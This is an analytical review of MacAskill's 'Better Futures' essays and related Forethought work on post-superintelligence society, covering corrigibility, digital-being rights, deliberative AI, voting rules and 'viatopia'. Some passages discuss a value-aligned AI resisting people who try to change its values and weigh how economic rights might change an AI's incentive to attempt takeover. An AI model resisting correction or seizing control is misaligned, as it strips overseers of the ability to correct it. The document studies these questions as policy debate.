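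MacAskill doubts that companies will build such an AI. They want models that give predictable moral judgments, stay close to the status quo and avoid controversy, and they have little reason to plan for a world in which humanity has lost control. Building one also carries a safety risk, because an AI that acts on its own view of the good may resist people who want to change that view. A fully corrigible AI, however, will accept changes from people with bad intentions. MacAskill says the trade-off between value-alignment and corrigibility may be real and major. He adds that people who are pessimistic enough about human decisions to prefer gambling on a possibly value-aligned superintelligence could not do so, because others would stop them.

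Forethought (2026) developed the idea in *AI character is a big deal* and *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*. An AI that is a good citizen would consider people other than its user. In October, *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) described situations in which that becomes difficult. People want AI to follow instructions, obey the law, avoid catastrophic harm, avoid concentrating power and submit to retraining, but in many situations it cannot do all five.

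One of MacAskill's scenarios involves a general who commands an army corps of autonomous vehicles, drones and robots through an AI system. If the general ordered a coup, there would be no soldiers to refuse. An AI that obeyed every order would make the coup possible. To refuse, the AI would have to judge that the order was unlawful, and it could make the same judgment wrongly about a lawful order in a real emergency. Letting the general retrain it would remove the safeguard. Corrigibility therefore requires deciding whose corrections the AI should accept, and the most dangerous cases are those in which the people entitled to correct it are abusing their power.

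### What humans owe to digital beings

MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. They can reproduce much faster than humans, use less energy, survive without air and in a wider range of temperatures, and travel between stars far more easily. Decisions about their rights could therefore affect most of the lives that will ever exist. Early decisions could also last, because an AI could enforce early laws indefinitely, or people who have grown used to owning AI systems might refuse to give them up.

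Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that the law could go badly wrong at either extreme, whether it treats digital beings as property or gives them full voting rights. Voting rights could shift power very quickly. If there were a million digital voters and their number doubled every month, they would outnumber living humans in just over a year. Elections might then go to whoever could afford to make the most copies. It is also unclear whether an uploaded human mind should count as a human or as a digital being.

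There are many options between these extremes. Welfare rights could include protection from suffering and the right to be turned off on request. Economic rights would let AI systems earn wages and own property, while political rights would give them a say in government. MacAskill says discussion so far has focused on consciousness and welfare, and he wants people to start discussing economic and political rights too. Some decisions may come soon, because corporations already have legal rights and there may be economic reasons to give AI agents similar ones. He would make any early decision temporary. He also suggests that other AI companies hire people to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has, and that governments and companies adopt statements of principle, even if these are vague at first.

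MacAskill expects that, if history is a guide, people will take the idea of digital rights too lightly. AI systems may not be able to correct this by asking for rights, because companies that profit from owning them have a reason to train them not to. An AI's statements are therefore poor evidence of whether it has experiences, since training could equally produce one that had none and still demanded rights.

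Granting rights too early carries a different danger, because an AI that can own property and act on its own behalf may be harder to control. But economic rights could also make people safer, because an AI that can earn money and spend it on its own projects has less to gain from a takeover and more to lose if one fails. This gives a weak AI good reason to accept wages, but it might not be enough for a much more powerful AI, whose takeover would be more likely to succeed.

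Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. MacAskill does not propose taking that risk. He wants to prevent AI takeover and counts the loss of human control as a danger of granting AIs rights too soon. But he says we might regard a flourishing AI civilization as "still pretty good," a judgment that many people would reject. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described this division between people who think a great future must be recognizably human in its values and people who think it must differ radically from humanity today, perhaps with AI successors in charge. He thought the two groups might compromise, but they would need to prevent either side from settling the matter before the other had a say.

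### AI that helps people think

MacAskill hopes that AI can help people answer such questions. He uses the term "deliberative AI" for tools that help people reason, forecast, reflect morally, coordinate and decide. He recognizes that AI could also make people worse at all of these. New ideas might come too quickly for anyone to assess, and whoever first developed very effective methods of persuasion could use them to gain power. AI could also produce sophisticated arguments for so many false claims that people could not tell which systems to trust.

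He nevertheless guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much. People may distrust it, institutions may have rules against it, and normal delays in adopting new technology could last longer than the intelligence explosion. His reasons apply better to governments, where privacy and procurement rules can keep officials from using the latest systems, than to individuals, who can start using a chatbot in minutes. Both errors could also happen at once, for example if ministers ignored good AI forecasts while voters trusted bad AI arguments.

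One response is to build certain tools sooner, such as fact-checkers, forecasting systems, policy advisers and AI that helps with diplomacy. An independent agency could also rate models on whether they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. It could test models for accuracy, sound reasoning and whether they can detect when they are making up an explanation of their own behavior. It could also test whether users understand an issue better afterward, which would penalize statements that are true but misleading.

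MacAskill is especially interested in using AI for macrostrategy, meaning research on the largest questions about humanity's long-run future. Developers could collect better data for judging conceptual reasoning, so that AI becomes good at philosophy sooner. Donors could then buy early access to the best models and pay for the computing power to run them on these questions. He argues that donors who fund human researchers today should be willing to fund AI systems that do the work better and at lower cost. Donors would still need a way to tell good research from research that only sounds good.

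In the same thread, a reader objected to using AI for moral reflection because its guidance could be badly wrong if moral sense theory is true and AI has no moral sense. On that theory, people tell right from wrong through something like perception or feeling. Moorhouse replied that he saw no strong reason why an AI could not reason about morality as humans do, but he thought it might instead produce something that resembles moral reasoning but is closer to telling people what they want to hear. Skills are easier to train when there are many uncontroversial answers to learn from, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like.

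The objection is about whether AI can perceive what it needs to reason about, and this reply addresses only whether it can reason. An AI without a moral sense could still point out a contradiction, correct a factual mistake or describe how a decision would affect someone the user had forgotten, but it would be less suited to deciding which of two consistent moral views is right. The objection is much stronger against an AI that replaces human moral judgment than against one that informs it. It also counts against MacAskill's hope for AI that pursues the good *de dicto*, since that AI would have to recognize the good without human help.

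Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) covers more specific tools. Related pieces cover "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools, tools for strategic awareness, and tools for collective epistemics (how groups work out what is true).

Better-informed people still need a good way to decide together. MacAskill criticizes plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, because it collects so little information. Consider 100 voters choosing among three candidates:

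| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality voting, although 60 of the 100 voters like A least. Under instant-runoff voting, C has the fewest first choices and drops out, and C's 25 votes go to B, who wins 60 to 40. Yet C would beat A by 60 to 40 and B by 65 to 35 in two-way contests. The Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, therefore elects C. Approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, also elects C if everyone approves of their top two.

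MacAskill also mentions sortition (choosing decision-makers by lot) and deliberative democracy (in which citizens discuss an issue in depth before deciding). As far as he knows, no major institution has significantly adopted the lessons of this research, apart from some use of instant-runoff voting, which he does not rate highly. AI could help voters understand the issues and express more detailed preferences, and realistic simulations could test voting rules before a new institution chose one.

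Voting reform is difficult because a new rule shifts power away from those who won under the old one. Superintelligent advice would not remove that obstacle, so MacAskill thinks the best time to adopt a better rule is when people create new institutions, before anyone has an interest in keeping the existing rules. Even then, a better rule can only combine the preferences of those allowed to vote, and its designers would have to decide whether digital beings can vote.

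## Viatopia and the debate over the whole approach

Better voting rules, AI advisers and treaties that expire are all meant to help society choose well later, but MacAskill writes little in the August 2025 essay about what kind of society could do that. In one item of the research agenda at the end, Forethought lists two ways to envision a good future. Researchers could ask what eutopia, the ideal end-state, looks like, or they could look for a good intermediate state from which society would very probably reach a near-best future. MacAskill calls these intermediate states "viatopias" and mentions two candidates. In a long reflection, there is little risk of catastrophe and no hurry, and people are free to work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. In a "grand bargain," people with different values divide the resources of the universe among themselves.

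### A waystation instead of a destination

Five months later, MacAskill explained the idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He compares humanity to a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will keep options open, and to lost travelers who climb to higher ground to see where they are. Both the teenager and the travelers can pick a good next stage without knowing their destination.

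The copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, defines viatopia more exactly in a footnote. Under this definition, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. MacAskill puts the value of the future given survival at 5–10% of the best feasible, so reaching viatopia would make the future at least five to ten times as valuable in expectation.

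This definition is looser than it sounds. A society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would just qualify. So would one with a 75% chance of the best future and a 25% chance of one as bad as the best is good, since 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For people who doubt that value can be measured on such a scale, MacAskill offers a stricter alternative, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This version excludes both examples and is closer to what most people would mean by a society being "on track."

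MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians decide what the ideal society is and aim for it. He objects that writers since Plato have described perfect societies that now look dystopian, and that our descendants would probably find our own ideals abhorrent. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one without an overall vision, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering." MacAskill compares this to walking uphill from wherever you are, when the highest hill may lie across a valley. He also thinks the transition to superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and that people will need a way to rank them. For example, they will have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and safer first.

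To describe what a viatopia needs, he adapts an idea from John Rawls, who called the things that rational people want whatever else they want "primary goods." Health, freedom of thought and wealth are examples. MacAskill's societal primary goods are material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. Society also has to be able to steer. For that, he wants it to:

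- keep a wide variety of futures possible;
- help people reflect on their values, and want to;
- organize debate so that better arguments win over time;
- make decisions in ways that help people realize what they value;
- be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional, and some of its items conflict. Arrangements that nobody can easily overturn are a form of lock-in, so the last condition limits the first. New technology can also create new ways to cause a catastrophe. David Mathers, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that the list does not mention concentration of power or wealth. The omission is odd because preventing autocracy is the first proposal in the August essay.

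### Markets, protopians and a new utopianism

Another commenter, identified only as Simon, suggested that markets might already be the best route to viatopia. Governments would stop any one company from controlling superintelligence and would tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge without anyone designing it. Simon based this on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he said show that markets without failures maximize social welfare.

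The philosopher Toby Ord, who promoted the long reflection with MacAskill, replied that the theorems do not show this. The first proves only that such markets reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which can be true of a world where one person does wonderfully and 8 billion are miserable. The second proves that markets can reach any such point, including the best one, but only after a transfer of wealth that may have to be enormous. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential and restated the proposal as markets, antitrust policy and redistributive taxes. He thought these familiar institutions were at least a good place to start.

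They are, but they depend on a government strong enough to tax whoever owns the superintelligence. Keeping such a government is one of the main problems the August essay addresses. Markets also respond only to those with something to spend. If the law treats digital minds as property, their interests will affect prices only to the extent that their owners care about them.

Simon also asked when a protopian and a viatopian would act differently, since protopians want abundance, peace and low risk too. MacAskill's example of speeding up or slowing down AI doesn't settle this, because a protopian could regard an AI catastrophe as the most urgent problem. The difference is clearer for proposals that solve no present problem, such as a treaty clause about travel beyond the solar system. A protopian has little reason to spend time on that clause, but a viatopian could consider it one of the most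 important. In most other cases the two would probably agree.

The futurist Kevin Kelly coined "protopia" in 2011. *Protopia* (Kelly, 2026) describes it more fully, as a plausible and desirable future marked by small improvements. Kelly considers utopia impossible, because new problems drive progress, and undesirable, because people keep changing their minds about what matters and one person's utopia is another's prison. These objections do little to weaken the case for viatopia, because MacAskill also expects people to change their minds and wants to leave them room to do so.

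Stephen Cave, who codirects the Institute for Technology and Humanity at Cambridge, is more willing than MacAskill to keep the word "utopia." In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, he argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which changes they want from AGI. He draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century to propose a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope." MacAskill cites similar history as a reason to abandon utopianism, but their positions are fairly close, because Cave wants AGI to help establish the conditions for flourishing. They still differ in that Cave writes about human flourishing, while MacAskill leaves open how much of a near-best future would be human at all.

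### How long a long reflection would take

Early estimates of the long reflection's length, collected on EA Forum's *Long reflection* page, range from centuries to millions of years. The difficulty over such periods is keeping the world from changing irreversibly while people think. The economist Robin Hanson argues, in excerpts collected in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, that many small local choices routinely add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic.

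The same EA Forum page describes a criticism that the plan is circular. To make the world safe enough for reflection, people would have to make large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions they were supposed to reflect on first. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the worry that restricting physical progress for so long could damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

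Reflection could also make values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if history were rerun, we should expect worse moral beliefs than we have now. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a thousand years of reflection might then undo our good luck. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a random walk, because many forces act on what people believe. That is true, but some of those forces, such as propaganda and competition for status, have little to do with whether a belief is right.

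MacAskill now thinks superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly that reflection might take little calendar time. Stefan Torges, a Forethought researcher, has the impression that people in the field seriously consider that it could take only weeks or months. In *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026), he argues that this view treats two processes as one. The first is learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs about questions that have a fact of the matter. AI can speed this up enormously, and Torges expects people to defer to AI on such questions once it has repeatedly proved right. The second, which he calls "becoming," is changing what you value and how you decide.

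Torges argues that being told where reflection leads doesn't change your values, because the change comes from going through the reflection yourself. If an AI simulated you many times and reported that, after enough reflection, you would want to fill the universe with a certain crystal, you still wouldn't want the crystal. Different ways of reflecting may also lead to different results, and Torges argues that on most plausible views no fact determines which one to trust. Handing the decision to an AI doesn't help, because you would have to choose between an AI that follows your present values and one that follows the values you would come to have. If there are moral truths, an AI could find them sooner, but people would still have to be moved by them. Torges therefore thinks AI can act as a mentor or friend but not as an oracle, and that becoming someone with different values takes place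 on the timescale of a human life.

The distinction is convincing, though the timescale is less certain. If people can copy their minds into computers, a person might live through decades of experience in a few days. For everyone else, Torges' argument makes a few months of reflection look much too short, at least if the purpose is for people to change and not just to get better advice. The argument also limits a worry MacAskill raises at the end of the August essay, that people will give helpful and morally aligned AI systems too little influence over the most important decisions. Giving these systems more influence would help people get the facts right, but it could not replace people's own part in deciding what to value.

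A period of reflection doesn't need a fixed length, however. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with one short enough to be politically feasible and letting those involved extend it. The leading country could pause frontier AI for a month, and its leaders might then decide they needed another month, and later several more. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution covering matters such as space and AI rights. If a month was too short, the delegates could adopt a one-year constitution and then negotiate again. MacAskill accepts that the process might take thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the reflecting themselves.

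This is the benign counterpart of a regime that uses ten secure years to obtain the next twenty, but it is harder to do. The regime gains power each time it extends its rule, whereas a country that extends a pause may fall further behind its rivals, which is likely to make each extension harder than the last. The idea also assumes that the people in charge will be wise enough after a month to see that they need more time.

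Wei Dai, whose comments had prompted the bootstrapping note, was skeptical about reflection of any length. Replying to the January essay, he wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so nobody can organize a debate to make the better ones win without first settling that question. He thought most people lacked the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI probably wouldn't help enough. He added that people often adopt moral views to gain status and have good reason not to admit it. He believed a viable viatopia would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

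The grand bargain avoids some of this, because the parties would only have to agree on who gets what, not on whose arguments are better. But they would still need to know what they wanted before they traded it away, since people who had reflected badly could bargain effectively for the wrong things. They would also need to keep one another from making threats and decide who counted as a party.

### Objections to aiming at the far future

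Mathers asked, more generally, why people should be any better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia. MacAskill does not appear to have replied to him, or to Simon or Dai, in that thread. His analogies suggest one answer, that good waystations are easier to recognize than good destinations. But we know education helps teenagers because we have seen millions of them grow up. Nobody has seen a civilization go through an intelligence explosion, so the case for any waystation has to rest on argument. That case is stronger for things useful in almost any future, such as avoiding a nuclear war, than for a particular constitution or voting rule.

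A stronger objection is that nobody can predict whether an action will make the far future better or worse. Suppose an action will change the future's value by a fixed amount, for the better with probability p and otherwise for the worse. Its expected effect is 2p − 1 times that amount. At p = 50% the expected effect is zero, however much is at stake, but at 51% it is 2% of the amount, which could still be enormous. The objection therefore works only if we cannot do even slightly better than a coin toss, or cannot tell when we are doing so.

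According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill calls doubtful tractability "the strongest argument against the better futures perspective." His reply that the same doubt would undermine the long-run case against AI takeover has some force, but it doesn't show that any particular proposal will help. Even effects over the next few years are hard to predict. Experts disagree, for example, about whether a large American lead in AI would make a slowdown more or less likely. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader calls his arguments "surprisingly robust" and expects the interventions to help on average, even if many have no effect. But MacAskill expects some of his ideas to be harmful, so a good average is useful only to someone who can avoid the worst projects.

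Parts of the research agenda may also be unanswerable. MacAskill asks how likely persistent path-dependence is this century, whether very rich people will act on ideology once they have satisfied their self-interest, and how far the expected future falls short of a near-best one. No experiment will settle these questions soon. He thinks applied research is more valuable at present because it is more likely to affect decisions. His applied topics include concentration of power, persuasion technology, ways to make binding commitments, technology that changes people's preferences or beliefs, and extremely accurate lie detection. For each topic, a researcher would briefly estimate its priority, work out how it should be governed, and then look for concrete things to do. This partly answers the same review's complaint that the agenda's main omission is comparing causes to find the best ones.

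A rough answer to a theoretical question can also be enough. In the calculation that opens the series, complete success on flourishing gains more than complete success on survival whenever S, the chance that humanity survives, is greater than F, the share of its potential that it achieves if it survives. A reader can apply this without knowing whether F is 5% or 30%, as long as it is lower than S. The comparison doesn't account for how tractable each goal is.

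The remaining objection is that if near-best futures are such a small target, humanity will probably miss, and would do better to improve society step by step. MacAskill leaves this partly open. In his agenda, he asks whether people should work only on raising the chance of a near-best future or also on improving mediocre ones. The answer depends on whether many possible futures lie between excellent and nearly worthless. If many do, a modest improvement has lasting value even when the best outcome is out of reach.

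MacAskill and Guive Assadi took up this question in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought published on January 21, 2026. They argue against the all-or-nothing picture and against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. One intermediate case is a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that wastes it. A reader on the EA Forum accepted that case but thought it unusual. The reader suggested that most lock-ins that predictably rule out the best futures would leave less than 10% of the possible value and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. If so, much of the disagreement is about words, and many of MacAskill's proposals are already ways of reducing existential risk.

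Tristan Katz, another commenter on *Viatopia*, worried that a positive vision of life after superintelligence could make people forget how dangerous the transition is. He wrote that such a vision should come with a clear statement that the priority is delay. Jonas Hallgren replied that people find it easier to work toward something than to avoid something, and that delay may not be possible. MacAskill does propose slowing the intelligence explosion, but not in the January essay.

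### Follow-up work and reception

Some later work follows from the essay's advice to donors, which included paying for AI systems to research humanity's long-run future. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from October, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed paying for AI labor during the intelligence explosion, what money might buy afterward, and why wealthy donors should consider delegating much of their giving to other people.

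Forethought has mostly followed MacAskill's preference for applied questions. Of the dozen pieces in its newsletter between October 17 and November 18, 2026, only Torges's is about what a good intermediate society would involve. Most of the others are about the speed of AI progress, concentrated power, the behavior of AI systems, or space.

Almost all the discussion of the essay has come from inside the effective altruism community, which MacAskill helped to found. The EA Forum hosted the comments on *Viatopia* and the highlight week in April 2026, for which it reposted the full text of the August essay. Jordan Arel, who has developed the concept further than anyone else outside Forethought, also writes there. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025), an entry in a longtermism essay competition, maps the groups whose support a viatopia would need. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that MacAskill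 cofounded, interviewed him in February 2026 for his sixth appearance on its podcast. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran an interview of about two hours on the series, but it too already worked on the long-term dangers of AI.

These readers have criticized the essay in detail, and several of their objections are serious. But most of these readers already accept that the far future matters enormously and that AGI may come soon, so their agreement is weak evidence for either assumption. The proposals have also had little scrutiny from the diplomats, space lawyers and legislators who would have to carry them out.
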